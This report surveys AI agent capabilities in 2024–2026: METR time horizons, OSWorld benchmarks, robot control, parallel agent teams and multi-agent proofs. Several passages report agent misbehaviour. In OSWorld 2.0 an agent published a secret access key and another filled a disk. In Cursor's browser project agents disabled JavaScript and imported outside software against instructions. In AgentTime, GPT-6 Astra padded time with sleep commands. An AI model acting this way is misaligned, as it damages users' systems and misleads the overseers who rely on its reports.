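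Agents are poor at checking their own work. Wang and colleagues had Claude read the complete logs of 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions, and trace each failure to its origin. The fatal error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Restoring an earlier state would have fixed only 35 of the runs, because in most of the others the agents would have followed the same faulty plan again.

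An early median is consistent with a risk of failure that is highest at the start of a task. But the median would also be early if the tasks were far beyond the agents' ability, and the logs cover only failed runs. The logs more strongly support Ord's original suspicion that agents rarely recover from mistakes.

### How far the horizon itself can move

All of these calculations start from the 50% horizon, which depends on the method used to fit success rates. In a March note, METR (2026) tried 11 other ways of fitting the success rates of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was then about 12 hours. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

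One experiment in the note shows that failing easy tasks can lengthen a model's 50% horizon under the standard logistic curve. METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The curve allows for almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few careless ones flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

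The choice of tasks matters even more. Without the small share of tasks that METR had made public, the same model's horizon was seven hours and 11 minutes, mainly because it had done so well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that four in five single timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and four in five expert estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks probably rank among the longest because their recorded times were too high. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

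*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data from 29 November 2026, found that accounting for failed human attempts, by contrast, raises horizons by 28 to 47%. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks are longer than their ratings, and the horizon has grown faster than the chart shows.

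Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether equal steps on the chart represent equal progress. They estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks in METR's newer set from the results of 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. They found that it hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's, mostly for models of the GPT-4 generation, whose horizons fall in the two-to-30-minute range. For the strongest models, the two sets of curves are nearly the same.

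Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without using task lengths. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show very well how fast models are improving at software tasks, but show less well how long those tasks are. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend. But METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and beyond that point difficulty might level off again or climb steeply.

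### What is left of the forecasts

The growth rate of models' time horizons has held up best, across different curves, noisy human times and a rescaling of difficulty. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes progress as still rapid, though harder to measure. Any one model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of about two, which is a lot when comparing two models released a month apart but shifts a forecast by little more than one doubling.

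The last step, from succeeding half the time to succeeding nearly always, is much less certain. The table shows each factor as a delay, assuming the growth rate and the shape of the curve stay the same.

| Change to the forecast | Horizon shorter by a factor of | Delay if it doubles every 7 months | Delay if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human times consistently off | 2.3 | 8 months | 5 months |
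| Four successes in a row, not one | 2.3 to 2.4 | 9 months | 5 months |
| 99% success, constant hazard | 69 | 3.6 years | 2 years |
| 99% success, k = 0.6 | 1,160 | 5.9 years | 3.4 years |

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* separates an agent's success on a typical task of a given length from its average success on all tasks of that length, and the choice between them changes even the 80% horizon by roughly a factor of ten. A forecast of the 99% horizon depends mostly on which curve is fitted to the data. METR's trend can support a forecast of when agents will complete week-long tasks half the time, but not of when an employer could leave them to do such tasks unsupervised.

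Better data would help, and some of it would take little extra work to collect. Zhao points out that benchmarks that already repeat their runs would only need to record whether each run is still on track at a few fixed checkpoints, and offer some tasks in both short and long versions.

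## Control of computers and robots, 2024 to 2026

The measurements so far come almost entirely from agents that read text and write code. But much office work is done in programs designed for a screen and mouse, and the 2024 forecasts required agents to use those too. Amodei also forecast that agents would operate robots and laboratory equipment.

### How an agent uses a screen

An agent that operates a computer runs the same loop as a coding agent, but with different tools. The model reads a screenshot, a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen, or the underlying structure of a web page, rather than the output of a command. It acts by pressing keys and clicking at specific positions, and after each action it can check a new screenshot to see whether the action worked.

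A coding agent can open a file by typing its name, but an agent using a screen has to work out exactly where the icon is. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) cites an analysis in which the creators of OSWorld, the best-known test of computer use, attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Faulty code also tends to produce an error message, while a misplaced click may change the wrong setting without warning. The screen can also change while the model is computing its next action, so a pop-up may cover the button by the time it clicks.

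### OSWorld, from under 10% to 90%

The XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld in April 2024. *OSWorld* (2024) describes 369 tasks, each with scripts that prepare a computer and check the result. According to a review by Epoch AI, most testers use only 361 of them because the other eight need Google accounts.

The agent gets a written instruction and a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. A task might be to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation or fill the background of an image with green. When the agent finishes, a program checks the state of the machine, so unusual methods aren't penalized. Partly finished tasks get no credit. About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, and the agent passes those by saying they can't be done.

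The human baseline comes from college students, who completed 72.36% of the tasks and typically took about two minutes per task. Epoch AI suspects that many of the slower attempts came from students who were still learning the software. Beating this baseline therefore means outperforming students who may never have used the image editor, a much lower bar than Amodei's condition that the agent outperform the most capable people.

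Leading models started at less than 10%. When Anthropic introduced computer use in October 2024, its Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% working from screenshots alone, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*, and 22% when allowed more steps. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser for the customer, reached 38% in January 2025.

In July 2025 the XLANG Lab changed most of OSWorld's instructions and scoring scripts to fix errors, and called the result OSWorld-Verified. Some of the later gains may therefore come from the repaired tasks. The human baseline still dates from 2024, and people might have done better on the corrected version too.

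Agent S, made by the company Simular, was the first system to pass the baseline, in December 2025. It scored 72.6% (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*), which beat the baseline by 0.24 percentage points, or less than one task out of 361. Single models followed in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7%, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld*, and DevStyler relays OpenAI's figure of 75% for GPT-5.4, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2. By August the lead over the baseline was clear. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86% and the best agent system at 90.2%.

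AI 2027 forecast that agents would score 65% on this test in mid-2025, against 70% for a typical skilled non-expert, as quoted in *Checking in on AI-2027*. In late September 2025 the best score was still a few points short of 65%. On 3 October an earlier version of Agent S reached about 70% by running each task ten times with GPT-5 and choosing the best attempt. Agents therefore reached the forecast score about three months late if "mid-2025" ended in June, and one month late if it ran through August. The forecast did better than the scenario's forecast for SWE-bench, but only if a system that gets ten tries counts. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 12 forecasters arrived at 71.9% for the best score at the end of the year, which was almost exactly right, but the site lets people revise their forecasts as results come in.

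### What the test leaves out

OSWorld's tasks are short. The median task requires six clicks, keystrokes or text entries, according to a count cited by Epoch AI. Only 12% of tasks need more than 20 such actions, and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, which takes 104, is to mark a set of multiple-choice exams and enter the results in a spreadsheet. Most of the others are small pieces of a larger job, so a perfect score would be little evidence that an agent could do work that takes a person a day.

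The test also doesn't always require an agent to use the screen. Epoch AI's reviewers went through every task and found that an agent can do about 15% of them by typing commands in a terminal. In another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with a short program. For example, an agent can fill each blank cell of a spreadsheet with the value above it by editing the file with a few lines of Python, where a person would use the spreadsheet application. The reviewers saw Claude Sonnet 4 download the software for this even though it had not been given a tool for running code. Agents that have such a tool score considerably higher on the official leaderboard.

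The shortcut is fine for someone who only wants the spreadsheet filled in. It is a problem for forecasts that depend on the score, because part of the rise from 10% to 90% reflects progress in programming, which was already under way. A company whose old accounting system can only be used through its screens would benefit less.

Many of the instructions are also vague. One asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides, which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it, and on two of the slides several boxes are grouped together. The two reviewers disagreed about whether this was too ambiguous to be fair. Such tasks partly test whether an agent can guess what a customer means, which is a useful skill but a different one from operating a computer.

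About 10% of the tasks had serious errors, such as a wrong answer in the scoring script. Unless the XLANG Lab has since repaired them, scores have little room to rise above the 90.2% reached in August 2026.

### Tasks of an hour or more

In June 2026 the XLANG Lab and its collaborators published *OSWorld 2.0*, a much harder test with 108 tasks. The tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as those in the original. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, up from about 30.

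In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, works through an old reimbursement website, finds the right amounts in a pile of receipts and matches them to bank charges. The employee's details are in an earlier report. While the agent is working, a new email changes what it should claim. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is played by another model.

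Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, so agents can be scored in two ways. The completion score counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. Both scores for some of the later models appear on *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's partners, and on Steel.dev, which tracks published results.

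| Model or system | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Simular's Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The companies' announcements usually give the partial score, which is easy to misread. Cross reported Sai's 73% as a success rate and concluded that Sai could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without help, but it had completed just over a quarter. An expense claim with one wrong account code can pass 26 of 27 checkpoints, but somebody still has to find the mistake.

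Small differences in the table mean little. The two rows for Claude Opus 5 are 13 points apart, even though both used the same effort setting. Steel.dev warns that the benchmark's June and August releases differ in both tasks and grading, and Anthropic changed some of the tasks and some of the grading for its run of Fable 5.1. Still, the overall rise is too large to dismiss. The best completion rate went from about 20% in June to somewhere between 30 and 45% a few months later.

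Costs have fallen as well. An attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72, or roughly $350 per completed task if detecting failures costs nothing. Simular reports $15.70 per attempt for Sai, or about $56 per completed task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists roughly 40 minutes per task for the model OpenAI released in September, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model also had a higher partial score (72.6% against 65.7%). OpenAI calculated both times in a simulation, on a subset of the tasks.

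The main obstacle for agents is now keeping track of the whole job, rather than clicking. In OSWorld 2.0, agents handled individual actions well but forgot constraints from the instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. Less than 7% of their activity went to recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Similarly, in the failed research runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the log often contained evidence of an error that no agent acted on.

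Some agents also did damage while working. One published a project's code along with a secret access key. Another noticed that the computer had only 398 megabytes of free disk space but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. A partial score based on the requested result can miss such side effects, so the team checked for them separately.

As in software, the models did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20 and 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes.

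### Two years behind software

In July 2025, METR estimated the gap between computer use and software by converting scores on nine existing benchmarks into time horizons. In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. On OSWorld and WebArena, a test of using websites, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or a few minutes at most. But they were growing at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind.

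The figure for OSWorld is rough because METR had only each model's overall score, not its results on individual tasks. It could not measure how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, so it assumed the same slope as in its software tasks. METR also had no full explanation for the gap. Inaccurate clicking could account for much of the poor performance on OSWorld, but agents also did poorly on WebArena, where they can read the structure of the pages directly.

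OSWorld 2.0 allows a crude check of the two-year lag. If METR was right, the time horizon for computer use in June 2026 should have been about the same as the horizon for software in June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 18 minutes. With METR's usual slope (b of about 0.86), an agent with that horizon should succeed on 87% of two-minute tasks and 19% of tasks that take 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 came close to both figures, scoring 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified and completing 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0.

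The close match is partly luck, since both tests mix tasks of many lengths and the agents did worse on the shorter OSWorld 2.0 tasks than this curve predicts. Still, it suggests that METR's estimate was about right and that the computer-use horizon kept growing without catching up with the software horizon. METR's software horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, was about 12 hours, or 40 times as long as 18 minutes. On the same assumptions, the two results for Claude Opus 5 imply a computer-use horizon of about 40 or 75 minutes. If those figures are roughly right, the horizon grew fast over the summer of 2026, but changes to the tasks and grading would make any calculated doubling time unreliable.

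METR has kept its general conclusion and says in its current FAQ that it still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Many professional jobs mix the two kinds of task. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows, agents can use code, files and the web as well as the screen. Graphical software is the main tool in only about a third of its public tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Snorkel AI's list for version 1.1 of the test with 47.5%.

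The slowest progress in METR's comparison was in a machine that moves. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

### Language models at the controls of a robot

Developers usually train a separate model to control a robot. Someone steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and the developers train the model on the recordings, as a roboticist explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. These models, many of them called vision-language-action models, turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A general language model has no such recordings to copy, so it has to reason about the images and issue commands or write a control program, much as it would on a computer.

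Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this in November with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model had to perform ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, it got five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting and layout.

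GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor, which together made up nearly half of its successes. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with a single piece of laundry in the washing machine. Many of these tasks would take a person seconds or minutes, so even the successes fall far short of a day of physical work. None of the tasks involves laboratory equipment.

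Results on real hardware are lower but rising quickly. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

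General models have overtaken specialised robot models on one ranking, where language models now hold the first two places. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks into an index based on a system's odds of beating π0, an older purpose-built robot model. Those odds grew 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. The jump looks smaller when measured by the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time, which rose from 25% to 43% over the same three months. Playground adds that the leading systems are still slow and expensive, and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

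A language model's success at controlling a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to handle the movements. Preset movements are not always enough, though. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 25% of attempts at a simple test when it chose from a list of preset movements described in text. When it worked from camera images instead, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder test, three times the rate of a conventional control program. Each attempt cost about $5, and Toropov had to adjust the set-up because the model responded so slowly.

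## Many copies working at once, faster than people, 2024 to 2026

The forecasts also depended on how many agents could run at once and how fast each would work. Amodei expected that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. In AI 2027, the fictional company runs 200,000 copies of its coding agent in March 2027, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times their normal speed. By September it runs 300,000 copies of a better agent at about 50 times human speed.

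### From a cluster to a number of copies

The number of copies of a model that a cluster of computers can run at once equals the tokens per second the cluster can generate divided by the tokens per second each copy generates. The training run gives an estimate of the cluster's total, because processing a token in training takes roughly three times as much computation as generating one afterwards.

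The following example rests on four assumptions, chosen only for illustration:

- The company trains its model on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.
- Training takes 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.
- The cluster is as efficient at generating text as it is at training.
- A person thinks at 100 tokens a minute (Aschenbrenner's figure), or 1.67 a second.

During training, the cluster processes about 3.5 million tokens a second (30 trillion tokens / 8.64 million seconds). It can therefore generate about 10.4 million tokens a second, enough to run about 6.25 million copies at the human speed of 1.67 tokens a second.

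That matches the "millions" of copies Amodei forecast, but not the speed. The same cluster can run only 625,000 copies at ten times human speed, or 62,500 at 100 times. A million copies at 100 times human speed would need 16 such clusters.

The third assumption is generous, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models. Agents also read far more than they write, although storing earlier calculations avoids much of the computation needed for rereading. The fourth assumption is little more than a convention. If an hour of human thought equals ten times as many tokens as assumed, the cluster can run only a tenth as many copies at each speed.

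Customers can already pay for extra speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. This mode does not speed up the tests and other programs that the agent has to wait for.

### Why copies do not add up

A hundred copies can do a hundred unrelated jobs in the time one copy needs for one. On a single job, they run into Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a share p of the work can be divided among n copies and the rest has to happen in sequence, then

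speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a job takes one copy 100 hours, and 90 of those hours can be split among copies. With 100 copies, that part takes 54 minutes, but the rest still takes ten hours. The whole job takes 10.9 hours, so 100 copies finish it only about nine times as fast as one.

| Share of the work that can be divided | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
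| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 9.9 times | 91 times | 500 times | 999 times |

Faster copies don't have this problem, because they also do the sequential part faster. On the 90% job, the example cluster's 6.25 million copies at human speed would be ten times as fast as one person. Its 62,500 copies at 100 times human speed would be 1,000 times as fast, if nothing in the job has to wait for slow software or the physical world. For any single large project, Amodei's claim about speed matters much more than his claim about millions of copies.

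The forecasters made large allowances for such limits. Amodei pointed out that some discoveries depend on earlier ones and that experiments take time. He guessed that powerful AI would speed up major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, but was very sceptical that it could fit a century of progress into a year. In AI 2027, the 200,000 copies make the company's progress on algorithms only about four times as fast.

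*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of language models in an experiment where each agent received its share of the work in advance, so the team did not have to decide how to split it. The law correctly set an upper limit on the speed-up, but the teams stayed well below it even on highly divisible tasks.

Part of the shortfall comes from the extra work of coordinating agents. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that parallel teams often take longer than one agent, because workers have to rediscover things the coordinating agent already knows, such as earlier decisions, and results that don't fit together have to be reconciled. The paper's own system takes this extra work into account before splitting a task, and was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code.

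Agents that edit the same program also get in each other's way. At Cursor, agents first coordinated through a shared file, which each agent locked while claiming a task. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Giving each agent its own copy of the code avoids the waiting but postpones 15 to 30% of the conflicts until the copies are merged, according to *CodeCRDT* (2025). In that paper's own experiments, which used a different method, parallel agents wrote 82 to 189% more code than a single agent. They were faster per character on five of six tasks, but with more code to write, that doesn't necessarily mean they finished the program sooner.

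*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds these losses to Amdahl's law by replacing n with n × E, where E is the team's efficiency. Cursor's twenty agents had an E of about 0.125. At that efficiency, 100 copies would have a speed-up of 5.8 on the 90% job instead of 9.2. Real teams may do worse, because the formula assumes E stays the same as the team grows. *SPD-RAG* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of 180 team configurations, in which overhead grew faster than the number of agents. If E falls fast enough, adding another copy makes the whole job slower.

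Kim and colleagues also found that teams with a central coordinator did 80.9% better on tasks that divide well. Independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for those with a coordinator.

Human review can be an even tighter limit. If 100 agents each deliver one piece of work an hour, and a person needs 15 minutes to check each piece, it takes 25 people to keep up.

But Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. When nobody knows how to solve a problem, one agent's discovery can save the others a lot of searching. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents share notes while they worked on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. A team solved as many tasks as a group four times its size whose agents worked separately, and the advantage grew with team size. Even the best result was only about 8% of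 the tasks. In another test, four agents shrank a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, beating the best human entry of 2,461. Working separately could be better when computing power was limited or when the agents had no clear measure of progress.

### A browser, a database and a compiler

The best-known software projects built by teams of agents all gave the agents some way to measure progress. The first was Cursor's web browser of January 2026, built after the company gave up on locks. Cursor's second design let agents read the shared state freely and rejected an agent's update only if the state had changed since the agent read it. The agents waited less, but with nobody in charge they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

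The design that worked had planners, which divided up the project, and workers, which each completed one task and ignored the rest. At the end of each cycle, another agent decided whether to continue. Cursor's Wilson Lin told Willison (2026), in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that the number of agents peaked at about 2,000, with around 300 on each machine. Once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it. But they had already built the system, divided the browser into separate streams of work and supplied the official web standards. The agents could also compare screenshots with a correct sample.

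The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly, but couldn't run JavaScript, which most modern websites need. One agent had switched JavaScript off because the part that runs it wasn't finished. The agents had also copied in outside software for some of the work, although Cursor had wanted a browser built from scratch. Lin tolerated small errors because requiring every change to work perfectly would have left agents waiting for each other. He never intended people to use the browser, and later wrote that it "fell far short of polished software".

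Cursor's other projects were closer to ordinary work. Over three weeks, agents moved part of Cursor's code from one web framework to another, adding about 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automatic checks but needed careful review. Cursor did merge into its product the code from a smaller project, in which one long-running agent made video rendering 25 times faster.

In July, Cursor had its old and new systems each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its documentation alone, and scored them on tests the agents had not seen. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports that with both systems using Grok 4.5, the new one passed 80% of the tests in four hours, while Cursor had to pause the old one before its second hour. Different mixes of models gave similar quality at very different costs. The hidden tests and shared model make this better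 evidence than the browser. It shows that better coordination helped, but not how much a team gains over a single agent. Lin suspects that most of the benefit comes from keeping irrelevant detail out of each agent's context window, and less from working in parallel.

Anthropic's best-known software demonstration used far fewer agents. In February 2026, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took two weeks and just under $20,000 to write a compiler, a program that turns code in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. Carlini writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that he spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment, because without near-perfect tests the agents would solve the wrong problem.

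While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the files, with a different random selection each time, so that the agents could look for different bugs in the remaining files. His intervention increased p in Amdahl's law, the share of the work that can be done in parallel.

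The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code, could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of most test suites. But it used GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers and programming languages. Lattner called the compiler "a competent textbook implementation", of the kind a strong team of undergraduates might produce.

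### Two proofs

By the autumn of 2026, much larger teams were producing much stronger results. In September, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with a researcher directing them and a platform designed for this kind of mathematics. In November, Anthropic repeated the project with 1,000 agents, general-purpose tools and no researcher directing them. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that they finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens and produced a proof a seventh as long.

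One agent led the team and assigned work to the other 999. They recorded tasks and notes in a shared database, and a program checked each finished proof. An earlier set-up ran the agents on a single machine, which reached its limit at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, storage or processing power.

The second project was about nine times as fast as the first, but the extra agents don't account for all of the speedup. The agents also ran on a newer model and started with 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results from the first project. Anthropic called it a "toy experiment", but it is strong evidence that a thousand agents can organise themselves on a project whose parts have to fit together exactly, at least when a program can check every part.

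The strongest result of the year was OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, unsolved for about 90 years. An internal model proved that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the team at 10,000 agents. They reached the solution 88 hours after the first one started, and a computer-checked version took another 17 hours.

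The 88 hours do not cover everything that made the result possible. OpenAI began after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, had been solved, which suggested that the problems were within reach. The rumours turned out to concern the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had worked on related questions for almost a year with both Claude and Codex. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before its release. However, OpenAI could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. OpenAI also tried several other problems at the same time, which used more than half of the 300 billion output tokens.

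The table compares three of the team projects. The rates in the fifth column assume that every agent ran the whole time.

| Project | Agents | Running time | Output tokens | Tokens per agent per minute | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | 140 million | 430 | $20,000 |
| Fermat, second project | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | 2 billion | 1,160 | $80,000 |
| Navier–Stokes | 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion | 2,460 | $6.5 million |

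The costs of the two proofs are estimates based on list prices and cover only output tokens. The Navier–Stokes estimate uses the price of GPT-6 Astra because the internal model has no public price. Willison used the same price when he estimated the cost of the whole effort at $15 million.

If people think at 100 tokens a minute, the agents in the two proofs wrote about 12 and 25 times as fast as a person thinks. Both speeds are within Amodei's range, but the agents did not necessarily finish work that much faster than people. The largest team had 10,000 agents, only 1% of a million copies. But the Navier–Stokes agents together generated about 410,000 tokens a second, so the example cluster could run 25 such teams, or 250,000 agents. Hardware for AI 2027's 200,000 copies is therefore plausible, though it is much less certain that so many copies could do anything useful together.

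The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that extra agents mostly provide speed, and that they add less and less to a team's ability to solve harder problems. He points out that OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This shows that token counts are a poor measure of research, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding agents, because experiments also need computing power. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a large team of agents can solve an extremely hard problem, but it doesn't show how much a team of 100 or 1,000 running the same model would have achieved, so Naam could still be right about diminishing returns.

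### Long runs and ordinary use

AI companies have also advertised how long a single agent can keep running, which is a different measure from task length. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had worked for more than 30 hours on a complex task, and OpenAI reported runs of more than 24 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

In an experiment from the autumn of 2026, three leading agents typically worked for only minutes on a task, even with no time limit. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave them 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. The median running time was 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The medians would probably be higher for real projects, since 52 of the tasks were exam-style questions. But the tasks also included software engineering, office work and research, and the agents worked at their highest effort setting.

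Ofengenden and Andriushchenko then asked the agents to work on each task for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, and Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. Except on open-ended work, Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested.

Astra sometimes filled the requested time by waiting. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs with transcripts clear enough to classify, the agent ran a sleep command after it appeared to have finished, and in 74 it rechecked earlier work. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the extra time raised the score on only about a quarter of the tasks. On one of those, a computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

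OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that users increasingly ran several agent tasks in parallel. It counted more than 5 million weekly users in June, about a fifth of them in office jobs outside software. Most of the parallel tasks are probably independent of each other, which avoids coordination problems, but someone still has to give instructions and check the results.

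In *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, Zehentleitner (2026) describes having seven agents build a software product in 78 hours. One agent coordinated the others, which worked on separate parts such as the user interface and the accounts. He recorded spending 20 to 24 of those hours on the project himself. Since his own work took at least 20 hours, faster agents or more of them could have made the project at most about four times as fast.

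## Measured task lengths in 2026: from five hours to a working week

At the start of 2026, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By November, the best models' horizons had reached about a working week. For much of that time, METR could not say how long the best models' horizons were, because those models could already do most of its tasks. METR changed the tasks twice in response, so some of the measured growth may come from changes to the tasks rather than improvements in the models.

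### More long tasks

METR's original set had only 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more, too few to precisely measure a model with a five-hour horizon. At the end of January METR moved to a larger set, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The new set has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take eight hours or more. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of those it removed or revised had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat.

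Adding more long tasks made the estimates more precise. The top of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon on the old set to 2.3 times on the new one. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the lengths of the other 26. It computed its intervals as if all these lengths were exact, and ErnestScribbler calculated that allowing for errors in the lengths makes the intervals 14% wider.

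METR retested 14 of its 33 models. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Horizon, old tasks | Horizon, new tasks | Change |
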